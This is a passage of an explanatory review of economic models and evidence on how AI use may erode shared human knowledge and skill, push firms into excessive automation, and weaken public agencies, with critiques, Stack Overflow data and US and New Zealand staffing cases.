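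When general knowledge, X, is scarce, it recovers if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is below 4 and shrinks further if the elasticity is above 4. This is because the reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, while the effort needed to maintain X is proportional to X². If X halves, a quarter of the former effort is enough to keep it at its new level. With an elasticity of 2, people still supply half of their former effort, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they supply an eighth, so knowledge falls further.

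When the elasticity is above 4, there is therefore a threshold level of general knowledge. A community that starts above it moves towards a good long-run level, while one that starts below it eventually loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI lowers the good long-run level and raises the threshold until the two meet. If AI becomes more accurate than that, general knowledge falls to zero wherever it starts.

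This can happen even with weak AI. In an example with the elasticity raised to 5 and the other invented numbers unchanged, the community pools enough learning that, without AI, people get the general question right 85 per cent of the time. It can recover from any setback that leaves this figure above about 13 per cent. But once AI has raised people's accuracy on their own cases from 68 to 73 per cent, the recovery threshold has risen and the good level has fallen until they meet at about 50 per cent. Any further improvement in AI destroys the community's general knowledge. No one has measured whether any real profession is this sensitive.

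### Pooling knowledge and limiting AI

A community can also become better at sharing what its members learn, which raises I. In the model this always helps, because the same effort adds more to general knowledge, which in turn makes effort more worthwhile. In the table's example, when AI has a precision of 3, doubling I raises the share of people who are right about both questions from 71 to 77 per cent.

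But this protection grows slowly. In very large communities, the AI accuracy at which knowledge collapses rises only with the logarithm of I. With an elasticity of 5, pooling ten times as much learning would let a community tolerate less than one extra unit of precision.

Pooling knowledge through AI also helps less reliably than pooling it among people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably help, and replacing them with a single global system worsens learning on at least one question.

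Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar derive a policy that changes τ instead. A regulator would add random noise to AI's advice so that people had more reason to learn for themselves. For communities that can collapse, the policy has two phases. During a temporary moratorium, AI gives no personal advice and people rebuild general knowledge until it is safely above the threshold. The regulator then lets AI return but permanently caps its accuracy at the level best for long-run welfare.

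*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes the two phases as necessary in general. But according to the paper itself, a community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium, and a moratorium cannot save one that has fallen below the threshold that applies even without AI. The paper also judges policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so any temporary loss from the moratorium counts for nothing. People who would have to do without medical or legal advice in the meantime might judge it differently.

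The cap would also be hard to set. For very large communities, the best accuracy is 1/α of the level at which knowledge collapses. Collapse is possible only when α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of that level. With an elasticity of 5, a regulator who set the cap 20 per cent too high would reach the collapse point.

### What the critics change

Everyone in the model belongs to the same short-lived generation and learns for the same private reason. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the model leaves out older people whose main activity is passing on what they know. She draws on anthropological work showing that about a third of adult women in every human population studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive. Older people who pass on their knowledge do not do so to solve a problem of their own, so better AI advice gives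 them no reason to stop.

In the equations, Robbins's older generation adds a fixed amount to the public signal, so general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in an extension where AI itself adds a fixed amount of general knowledge, as it can in games or formal proofs, where a computer can check the answers. They also show that more accurate advice still lowers general knowledge, though not to zero.

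The difference can be large enough to make accurate AI beneficial instead of harmful. Suppose older experts in the table's example supply a tenth of what the whole community contributed before AI. With AI at a precision of 6, people are then right about both questions 74 per cent of the time instead of 52. With perfect advice the figure is 73 per cent, well above the 65 per cent without AI. The figure still peaks at an intermediate level of AI accuracy, at about 77 per cent, but more accurate AI lowers it only slightly.

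However, Robbins's objection depends on the supply of older experts. If younger people learn less, the next older generation will have less to pass on, and the contribution will not stay fixed.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise five objections in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, an appraisal that shares its main title with Lovett's article. The most damaging is that AI can produce general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structure any biologist can use. The extension about formal proofs and games addresses this objection only in part, because it holds AI's contribution to general knowledge fixed as AI's advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let that contribution grow with accuracy. If it grows fast enough, better AI leaves the community with more general knowledge, and the main result no longer holds.

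AI might also make human effort go further, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case where better AI also improves pooling. They find that general knowledge still disappears as AI becomes more and more accurate if pooling improves more slowly than a rate they calculate. Neither paper answers the empirical question of whether pooling improves that slowly.

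Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which they say everything depends. Doctors and lawyers may keep learning even when AI answers well, because they have licences and reputations to protect and can be held legally liable. The elasticity matters a great deal for whether there is a threshold, but less for whether AI can become too accurate, since welfare eventually falls in the table even though the elasticity there is only 1. A profession that requires its members to learn a minimum amount would get much the same protection as one with Robbins's older experts.

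They propose to estimate the elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times. But their elasticity measures how effort responds to the accuracy of AI, while the elasticity that has to exceed 4 measures how effort responds to the reward for it. They accept that such a study would not directly estimate the original model's elasticity. It could still show in which professions people stop contributing.

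They also object that the model's categories of knowledge are fixed, although technologies tend to create new ones. Skill in judging an AI system's output, for example, might partly make up for what people lose, but it would overturn the result only if it also kept general knowledge up to date.

Kallel and El Louadi's historical objection does not change the result or its size. Socrates feared that writing would weaken memory, and people had similar fears about printing and the internet. These false alarms are a reason to demand good evidence for new warnings. Kallel and El Louadi accept, though, that writing stored the results of reasoning, while AI can replace the reasoning itself.

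Finally, they consider the cap on accuracy politically infeasible. No developer wants to make its product worse, accuracy has too many dimensions to regulate easily, and countries would have to act together. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, adds that markets reward private prediction much more than checking and sharing knowledge. He expects resistance from the United States in particular, because so much of its economic power rests on industries that sell information. Even if these objections rule out a cap, the harm could still be real. Kallel and El Louadi prefer to strengthen universities, open repositories and professional bodies, which a country can do alone.

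### What happened to Stack Overflow

Programmers have used Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, since 2008. It is a good place to look for the first step in the argument because it counts its questions and anyone can read the answers.

Kallel and El Louadi describe a 2024 study in which del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs examined the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To account for any general decline in programmers' questions, the researchers compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Relative to these comparison groups, the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter.

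Users have since almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78 per cent fewer than a year earlier. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the July 2026 count was 0.7 per cent of the 207,204 questions that users posted in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

AI cannot account for that whole decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* both show that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI arrived. The fall of a quarter is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than the fall of 99 per cent, though it covers only the first six months.

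Fewer questions need not mean less new knowledge if most of the missing ones would have been repeats. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Sharma and Li examined 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and counted those that combined technical topics for the first time. After ChatGPT's release, the number of such questions rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,672 a month. That increase cannot have lasted, because the site now receives fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

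Programmers may also be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi say the data cannot show whether knowledge has disappeared or moved. The difference matters to the public-knowledge argument only if the private material eventually reaches other people. A chat that only one programmer and an AI company can see does not help the next programmer unless the company trains a model on it.

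The evidence therefore supports one step of the argument: people share less of their reasoning in public when AI can answer them privately. It does not show that programmers as a group know less or make worse decisions. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that it would count against the theory if, for example, people regularly used the time they save to work on harder problems and shared the results. They would also expect AI's advice to get worse as public knowledge shrinks. But the original equations treat the accuracy of advice as fixed, so that test applies to their extension of the model rather than the original.

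### When AI learns from its own output

The quality of AI itself can also be a shared resource. When developers train AI on text that earlier AI produced, its output can lose variety and accuracy, a process known as model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) treats this as a social dilemma. In its model, pairs of people work on a joint product and share its value equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work, but AI's output gets worse as more people use it.

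In one of the paper's numerical examples, two people who do the work themselves produce 4.5 at a cost of 2 each, for an average payoff of 2.5. Using AI costs 1.5, which saves 0.5, and the user and her partner split any loss in quality equally. People therefore gain by switching to AI until its use has reduced the value of the product by 1, which happens when half the population uses it. At that point each user saves 0.5 but lowers the product's value by 1, and the average payoff has dropped to 2.25.

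Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would have done the work without AI and end up split between doing it themselves and using AI. They conclude that society would be better off without generative AI for such tasks. But their equations show that a small amount of AI use would be better still. In this example, the average payoff is highest, at 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI. The problem is that more people use AI than the population would jointly choose.

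In the model, AI raises welfare when it does tasks that nobody would do otherwise, such as routine transcription, even if its quality declines. But if people who use AI for transcription get used to relying on it for journalism too, the loss in journalism can outweigh the gain from transcription.

These results depend on the assumptions that quality falls with use and that AI never does better work than a person. Developers would weaken the first assumption if they could filter out AI-written text or train on answers that a computer had checked. Baumann and colleagues recommend labelling and detecting AI-generated material for this reason. Their model does not track human skill, so it cannot show whether people could still do the work after years of leaving it to AI.

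### Debts that come due in a crisis

Skill is central to Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a working paper marked as preliminary. Meng gives each person a stock of skill, meaning her ability to reason and check things unaided, and a stock of cognitive debt. The debt consists of work she has produced with AI that she could not reproduce, check or correct herself. If a is the share of demanding steps she hands to AI, the two stocks change as follows:

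skill_next = (1 − δ) × skill + ℓ(1 − a) + ν × practice

debt_next = (1 + r) × debt + d(a) − ρ × practice

Skill fades at the rate δ and grows through the work she still does herself, measured by ℓ. Debt grows at the rate r, because gaps in understanding make new gaps easier to acquire, and d(a) is the new debt she adds by using AI. Deliberate practice without AI builds skill and reduces debt.

On an ordinary day, her output is her skill multiplied by a factor that rises with her use of AI, and the debt does no harm. When AI fails, or gives a confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar problem, she gets less help from it and also loses output in proportion to her debt. So she may sensibly take on some debt, as a firm may borrow. Meng worries that part of the harm falls on other people.

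They do so partly because AI failures can affect everyone at once. The 100 agencies could lend each other teams because their systems failed at different times. If they all used the same AI model, one fault could stop all of them on the same day, and each would need its own team. In Meng's model, the probability of a crisis therefore rises with the ratio of debt to skill in the whole population and with the market share of the largest AI systems.

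#### Quiet periods

People in the model see neither that ratio nor the true risk. They judge the risk from how often crises have happened:

perceived risk_next = (1 − λ) × perceived risk + λ × (1 if there was a crisis, 0 if not)

λ is how fast people learn from experience. If λ is 0.1, each quiet period reduces the perceived risk by a tenth of its current level, so a perceived risk of 10 per cent falls to 9 per cent after one quiet period and to about 3.5 per cent after ten. As people feel safer, they use AI more.

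Meanwhile the true risk can rise. In his charts, Meng assumes that skill fades by 4 per cent a period and debt grows by 10 per cent. After ten periods, someone who left every demanding step to AI and never practised would have two thirds of her skill left, and her existing debt would be 2.6 times as large. Even without new debt, her ratio of debt to skill would almost quadruple. If everyone did this, the true risk would rise from 10 per cent to 34 per cent under one of the risk formulas Meng allows.

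Meng names this divergence after Hyman Minsky, the economist who argued that calm financial markets encourage the borrowing that leads to the next crisis. The result depends heavily on how people learn. Meng first attributes it to rational Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs correctly in light of all the evidence, but later states that the belief rule is adaptive and misspecified. A fully Bayesian person who understood how debt affects risk would know that debt builds up in quiet periods, and would not necessarily feel safer.

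Long stretches without a crisis also become less likely as the true risk rises. In the example, the chance of ten quiet periods in a row is only about one in eight. A single crisis after that would raise the perceived risk from 3.5 to about 13 per cent, more than undoing the earlier fall. Meng's proof describes what happens while a quiet stretch lasts, and it leaves out deliberate practice, which people choose to do elsewhere in the model. Enough practice could keep the ratio of debt to skill from rising.

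#### After a crisis

Meng argues that a crisis can make people rely on AI more rather than less when they have to meet a fixed output target. If a worker's skill has dropped by a tenth, the factor by which AI multiplies her skill must rise by 11 per cent to keep her output the same. She therefore uses more AI, practises less than she needs to, and enters the next crisis with more debt. This happens only if meeting the target now is worth more to her than recovering her skill.

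Meng also predicts that the most skilled people will lose skill fastest, because AI multiplies skill, which gives them the most reason to use it. Whether this holds depends on the task. In a study of customer-support workers that Kallel and El Louadi cite, the least experienced gained most from AI. Meng accepts that in such cases the less skilled would use AI more and lose skill faster.

Several of the objections to Acemoglu and colleagues apply here too. Nobody has measured how fast cognitive debt grows, or shown that it grows by itself. A programmer who doesn't understand an old piece of code may no longer need to once her firm replaces it. Meng also treats skill as a single quantity, although someone can lose one skill while gaining another. He does allow for AI tutors, which build skill and reduce debt, so his warning is about AI that does the thinking for its user.

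Meng proposes a corrective tax on AI use, equal to the costs that one person's use imposes on others. The tax would rise during quiet periods, when debt is building up and people are least worried about it. One part covers the added risk of a crisis for everyone, another covers the loss of people who can check AI's work and teach the next generation, and the last covers competition. When most workers use AI heavily, employers come to expect more output from all of them, so a worker who cuts back alone to protect her skill falls behind.

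## The view that competition makes firms automate against their own interest

Competition can put firms in the same position as Meng's workers, who would be worse off if they cut back on AI while others did not. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI even though those workers are also customers. Each firm keeps everything it saves on wages, while all the firms in its market share the resulting fall in sales.

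The shared resource in this model is customers' spending, not competence, and the model's results do not depend on whether anyone can still do the work by hand. The model is relevant here because it describes the incentive to automate more exactly than the accounts of lost expertise do. It has formulas for how much firms automate, how much they would automate if they decided jointly, and what tax would eliminate the difference.

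The idea is older than AI. According to Skidelsky (2019), Karl Marx argued that competition forces every firm to invest in labour-saving machinery, although owners as a class gain nothing from it. The first firm to mechanise has an advantage only until its rivals catch up. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, owners can also lose because automation leaves their customers with less to spend.

### What one firm counts

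The model has N identical firms. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises. A firm that has automated a share a of its tasks pays an integration cost of k × a to automate the next one.

Displaced workers recover part of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. The spending that the market loses for each automated task is

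l = share of income spent in this market × share of lost income not recovered × w

The N firms produce equal amounts and sell at the same price, so they divide customers' spending equally. When a firm automates a task, spending in the whole market falls by l, but the firm's own revenue falls by only l/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

A firm stops automating when the next task would save no more than it costs in integration and lost sales, which is when s = k × a + l/N. It therefore automates the share

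a = (s − l/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole of l and automate only

a = (s − l) / k

When a formula gives a number below 0, the firms automate nothing, and when it gives a number above 1, they automate everything. Otherwise, the two rates differ by l(1 − 1/N)/k, which is how far the firms automate beyond the rate that would maximize their joint profit.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income in this market, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income. Then s is 0.7 and l is 0.35. With seven firms, each loses only 0.05 in sales for every task it automates. If k is 1, the firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for them jointly. The table applies these figures to a firm with 100 tasks.

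| Share of tasks automated | Change in the firm's profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 35% (joint optimum) | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| 65% (separate decisions) | +1.6 | 54.5 |

The firms still gain from automating, but only about a quarter of what they could have. If they all agreed to stop at 35 per cent, a firm that secretly went on to 65 would gain 4.5, and each of the other six would lose 1.5. If all seven did this, each would gain 4.5 from its own decision and lose 9 from the others'.

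A single firm that owned the whole market would automate 35 per cent, because it would bear all the lost sales. A very large number of competing firms would automate 70 per cent, twice the level that would be best for them as a group.

Joint profit is a lenient benchmark because it gives no weight to workers' income. With these numbers, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation.

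Cheaper AI raises both rates by the same amount, so the gap stays the same until one rate reaches 100 per cent. AI that is more productive than a worker widens the gap. Each firm has another reason to automate, because it could take sales from its rivals, but when all firms automate, none gains market share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that this does not show that better AI is harmful overall, because customers also get more goods for their money.

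### When every firm ends up worse off

In the example so far, the firms are better off with automation than without it. The model becomes a prisoner's dilemma if AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker and easy to install. If AI costs 0.8 and k is 0, with the other numbers unchanged, a firm saves 0.2 on each task and loses 0.05 in sales, so it gains 0.15 by automating. But if all seven firms automate, each saves 0.2 and loses 0.35.

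| | This firm keeps its workers | This firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| The other six keep theirs | 0 | +0.15 |
| The other six automate | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The figures are changes in profit per task. Whatever the others do, each firm is 0.15 better off if it automates, so automating is a dominant strategy. All seven firms automate, and each earns 0.15 less per task than if they had all kept their workers.

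The 100 agencies that closed their manual teams were in the same position. Closing a team was good for one agency and bad for the group when b < c < N × b. The corresponding condition here is l/N < s < l.

The dilemma depends on AI saving firms only a modest amount. If AI cost 0.3 and still needed no integration, it would save twice as much as the market lost in spending, and the firms would maximise their joint profit by automating everything. By that measure there would be no over-automation, even though workers would have lost 70 per cent of their income.

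### Why promises do not help

As with the agencies, a firm gains by breaking its promise even if it trusts the others to keep theirs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms have trouble checking how much their rivals have automated, and that a firm that has paid to replace its workers cannot easily reverse the decision if the others retaliate.

A partial agreement helps outsiders more than members. If four of the seven firms in the first example set their rate jointly, they automate 50 per cent of tasks, while the other three stay at 65 per cent. For every 100 tasks, the members' gain rises from 1.6 to about 2.8, and the outsiders' gain rises to 4.6.

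This result depends on spending falling by the same amount for every task. If sales instead collapsed at some threshold, promises could help, as they could among the agencies that needed 40 teams.

### Which policies change the decision

A policy changes a firm's automation rate only if it changes what the firm gains or loses by automating the next task. The table compares several policies, using the first example.

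| Policy | Firms automate | Joint optimum | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive a fifth of profits | 64.5% | 35% | 29.5 |
| Retraining raises recovered income from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not a firm has replaced them. It raises sales, but by an amount that does not depend on the firm's decision to automate. It can make matters worse when s is below l, because higher sales may attract new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller share of the spending it destroys.

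A tax on profits fails for a different reason. It takes the same share of profit whatever a firm chooses, so the most profitable choice stays the same. If one choice would earn a firm 100 and another 90, a 25 per cent tax reduces these to 75 and 67.5, and the firm still prefers the first. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume here that the amount of tax revenue reaching the market does not depend on how much the firms automate.

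When firms share profits with workers, some of the owners' gains return to the market as spending, so each firm has slightly more reason to protect sales. But even if workers received all the profits, the firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks. No firm would voluntarily share profits for this purpose, because each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

Retraining works mostly by making automation less harmful. In the table, firms automate slightly more after retraining improves, because they lose fewer sales for each worker they displace. But the joint optimum rises much more, which halves the gap between the two. Wage insurance, which replaces part of a displaced worker's lost pay, would have the same effect.

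#### The tax on each automated task

A corrective tax charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals. A firm already bears l/N itself, so the tax is l − l/N, or

l(1 − 1/N)

With l at 0.35 and seven firms, the tax comes to 0.30. It reduces the saving per task from 0.7 to 0.4. Each firm also subtracts its own lost sales of 0.05, and so chooses to automate 35 per cent of its tasks. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same tax exceeds the 0.15 that a firm would gain by automating, so no firm automates.

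Even an inexact tax would be useful. A tax of 0.15 would reduce automation in the first example to 50 per cent and, if the government returned the revenue to the firms, recover three quarters of the lost profit. The government would need a record of which tasks firms had automated, a practical problem that the formula does not address.

Whether firms gain from the tax depends on where the money goes. A firm with 100 tasks would pay 10.5. If the government returned the money to all firms in equal shares, each would keep the full gain of 6.1 from the joint optimum. If it spent the money outside the market, each firm would be 4.4 worse off than with no automation, and so also worse off than without the tax. If it paid the money to workers as a fixed sum and they spent half of it in the market, each firm would be 0.9 better off than with no automation, which is less than the 1.6 it gained before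 the tax. Compensating workers would therefore cost firms money, even though the tax removes waste.

If AI becomes so cheap and easy to install that full automation would maximise firms' joint profit, there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. Displaced workers still do not get their income back, so in that case Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits, which would return some of the owners' gains to households.

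### Where the lost spending goes

When a firm automates a task, the wages it stops paying become income for its AI supplier and its owners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the firm stops paying a worker 1, pays an AI supplier 0.8 and keeps 0.2. The economist Albrecht (2026) makes this objection in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, responding to a scenario in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. Every dollar of output is income to someone, and owners either spend that income or save it, which finances investment.

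Albrecht was criticising an essay by Citrini Research, days before the first version of *The AI Layoff Trap* appeared, but his objection also applies to the central assumption of that paper's model. In the model, each automated task reduces sales by 0.35 because the displaced worker would have spent that much in the market, while the people who now receive the money spend nothing there. If owners and AI suppliers spent 35 per cent of that money on the same products, sales would not fall.

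Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend part of their profits in the market. That spending narrows the gap, but in the prisoner's dilemma the owners would have to spend 175 per cent of what they saved to replace the lost sales. That calculation leaves out the AI suppliers and their employees, who receive four times as much as the owners save.

Their main reply is that the money goes to other products. Wealthy owners already have most of the everyday goods they want, so they buy luxuries or financial assets, and a firm that makes everyday goods cannot quickly switch to luxuries. This is a good reason to expect mass-market firms to suffer, but it does not by itself show a loss for the whole economy, because firms that sell luxuries would gain.

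Falling prices also offset part of the loss. Albrecht calls prices the natural brake on a spiral of layoffs, since customers can buy more when goods are cheaper. In the basic model, firms sell the same quantity however much they automate, so lost spending only lowers the price. When all seven firms automate in the prisoner's dilemma, the price of each unit falls by 0.35. People who have kept their incomes benefit from this, but the model doesn't include that benefit because it measures wages and profits in money.

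#### Falling interest rates

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider saving the deepest form of the objection. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so automation that moves income to owners increases saving. In an economy without frictions, the interest rate then falls until other people borrow and spend the extra savings. Total spending recovers, which removes the case for a corrective tax.

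Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this reasoning for such an economy, but they argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. Their model covers a single period and has no interest rate, so they present this as a supporting argument rather than a result. They are working on a fuller model.

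The case for the tax therefore depends on the state of the economy as well as on competition. Albrecht notes that large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which absorbs savings. This spending should also keep interest rates up while it lasts, so the first condition seems more likely to hold after an investment boom than during one.

Displaced workers often have trouble borrowing, which can make automation excessive even when there is only one firm. The expression l(1 − 1/N) would not measure that harm, since it is zero for a single firm.

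The objection is much weaker when the shared loss is competence, because lower interest rates can replace lost customer spending but cannot supply engineers who were never trained. The formulas would still hold if l stood for expertise lost per automated task, provided the loss was proportional and the firms shared it equally.

### New jobs and lower wages

If displaced workers recovered all their lost income, l would be zero and the firms would choose the joint optimum without a tax. If they found better-paid work, l would be negative and the firms would automate too little. Suppose displaced workers in the first example earned 20 per cent more than before. Each automated task would then add 0.1 to spending in the market, but the firm that automated it would receive only a seventh of that. The firms would automate 71 per cent of tasks when 80 per cent would be best for them jointly, and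 the right policy would be a subsidy.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely in the near term. They cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, which found large and persistent earnings losses among displaced workers. That evidence fits the model only partly, because sales depend on what all workers earn, and a technology can leave the people it displaces worse off while creating well-paid jobs for others.

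Albrecht expects people to remain employable even if AI is better at everything. If AI is 100 times as good as a person at coding and 10 times as good at in-person care, it gives up ten hours' worth of human coding for every hour's worth of human care it provides. A person gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. He also points out that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived, because cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. These are reasons to expect work, but not necessarily at the old wage, and he accepts that wages may fall in some tasks.

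Lower wages reduce the incentive to automate. If the wage in the first example dropped from 1 to 0.6, firms would automate 27 per cent of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 9 per cent, so the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 18. It would close once the wage fell to about 0.32, just above the cost of AI. Firms would then have no reason to replace anyone, but the workers who kept their jobs would earn less than a third of their former pay.

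The labour market does not yet show displacement on the scale the model requires. Fortune (2026) reports that in April the Yale Budget Lab found mostly stability in AI's effects on US employment. The investment firm a16z cites this finding to argue against predictions of mass job loss, though Fortune names the economist Anton Korinek among critics who reject most of its argument.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their model identifies a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. They would look for falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. An ordinary recession can produce the same combination, so a convincing test would also have to show that automation reduced sales by lowering workers' incomes.

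## The view that governments and other institutions stop depending on people

A public agency does not lose sales when it automates, and in most countries one finance ministry controls the budgets of all the agencies. The ministry is therefore much like the single owner who would have stopped the 100 agencies from closing too many teams. But a single owner does better only if it counts the whole cost, and public budgets make part of that cost easy to miss. Some researchers also argue that a state that no longer needs people's work will have less reason to serve them.

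### What a public budget leaves out

An agency that closes its manual team saves the salaries that same year. The harm comes only if the automated system fails, perhaps ten years later, and it falls on other agencies that would have borrowed the team, the government then in office, and people whose payments stop.

Budgets do not show this cost because they list the money a government expects to receive and spend, usually over the next few years. Trained staff appear only as salaries, and accountants do not record employees' skills as an asset because employees can leave. Governments do budget for some uncertain costs. When the US government guarantees a loan, it records the expected cost because it knows how much it has promised to pay and how often past borrowers have defaulted, but it has no such record for closed teams.

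Suppose a finance ministry runs the agencies in the threshold example. It has closed 60 of the 100 teams without harm and is considering closing the last 40, which together cost $40 million a year. Without them, a failure that happens about once in ten years would cost each agency $30 million, or $3 billion in total. That is an expected loss of $300 million a year, so the ministry should keep the teams. But there is a 66 per cent chance that no failure will happen during a four-year term of office, in which case a government that closed the teams could report a saving of $160 million and no losses. Even after a failure, part of the $3 billion would not appear in the government's accounts, because it would fall on people such as families who wait three months for their benefits.

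The ministry also has trouble finding out which teams matter. The agencies' managers know best, but they have a reason to exaggerate, since a convincing warning protects their budgets. If the ministry ignores all such warnings, it will ignore the true ones too. A cap on staff numbers means the ministry doesn't have to judge the warnings, but under a cap a surplus clerk counts the same as the last person who can run the payments by hand.

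US auditors have found agencies that cut staff without assessing the effects. The Pentagon shed about 78,000 civilian posts in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, although the law requires an analysis of the impact before such a reduction. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the department had no plan to review what the cuts had done. *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO found a similar omission at the federal disaster agency. These cases support the point about budgeting but provide little evidence about automation.

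### Staff cuts in the United States

Most of the federal job losses of 2025 came from the Trump administration's effort to shrink the workforce, not from automation. The administration offered employees deferred resignation, dismissed recent hires and abolished posts. The government used AI mostly to cope with the losses.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is the best-documented case. It had 27 per cent fewer employees in 2026 than in 2025, according to a news report cited by Collins (2026) in *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*. In May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the lost staff, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says*.

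But some of the people who left had been building the AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, found that the agency's research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. Another team, which tried out AI tools for the whole agency, had lost half its staff by May 2025, and the IRS paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. The agency later brought back some of the recent hires it had dismissed, but moved many of them to other work because so many of their colleagues had left. It still planned to use more AI but had not identified the skills it would need.

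The IRS has moved some tasks to machines. Its voice bots and chatbots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from just over 5 million a year earlier, although that count does not measure how many taxpayers got the help they needed. Other tools, most still in development, read old computer code and draft modern replacements. One works on a system written in a 60-year-old language. The IRS expects to need fewer people who know the old languages, and if the new code works, the agency can probably do without that skill.

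In other parts of the agency, AI was of little use without staff. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model that selects tax returns for audit, because there might be nobody left to do the audits. Officials also expected that fewer audits would leave them with too little data to train such models. Audits produce shared knowledge as a by-product, as private problem-solving does in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's theory.

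The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civilian workforce, lost 35 per cent of its own employees between the end of 2024 and March 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Warns OPM Workforce Cuts Could Worsen Longstanding Skills Gaps* reports that 57 per cent of those who left had at least 11 years of federal service. OPM also lost 41 per cent of its employees under 30, so it lost experts and many of the people who might have replaced them. Its 2027 budget proposal calls for more AI to help offset the cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could not assess the full effect because OPM declined to provide documents or answer written questions.

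The Education Department disputes that its cuts did much harm. Its inspector general found that it had lost 1,579 workers, 40 per cent of the total, and that some technology offices with duties set by law had no employees left. FedScoop's *Education CIO office lost more than half of its employees* reports the department's reply that it had kept fulfilling those duties for more than a year. The inspector general said the department had given no evidence of this. Managers at the department's research institute reversed some of the cuts there, as Newhouse (2026) describes in *Rehired researchers, restored contracts*.

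Fewer auditors now check such claims. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19 per cent since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

### Plans in New Zealand and the Netherlands

New Zealand's government linked its public service cuts to AI from the start. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that the government would cut 8,700 public service jobs, 14 per cent of the total, by mid-2029. AP's *New Zealand’s government plans to cut 14% of public sector jobs* (2026) reports that she expected to save NZ$2.4 billion and demanded faster adoption of AI. The plan exempted doctors, teachers and the military.

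The target of 55,000 posts equals about 1 per cent of the population and would return the public service to its size in 2017. It was not based on a list of tasks that AI could do. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) examines 16 official documents and finds little detailed modelling of the savings or the cost of more AI. Officials had warned ministers that a cut to 55,000 could increase the risks to performance and advised taking two more years. The public service commissioner, Brian Roche, backed the faster timetable and wrote that the target "should be seen as a minimum", so that the government would get the full value of AI. Officials also warned that relying on a cap alone could lead to worse services and regulatory failures, but the documents give ministers little idea of how large these effects could be.

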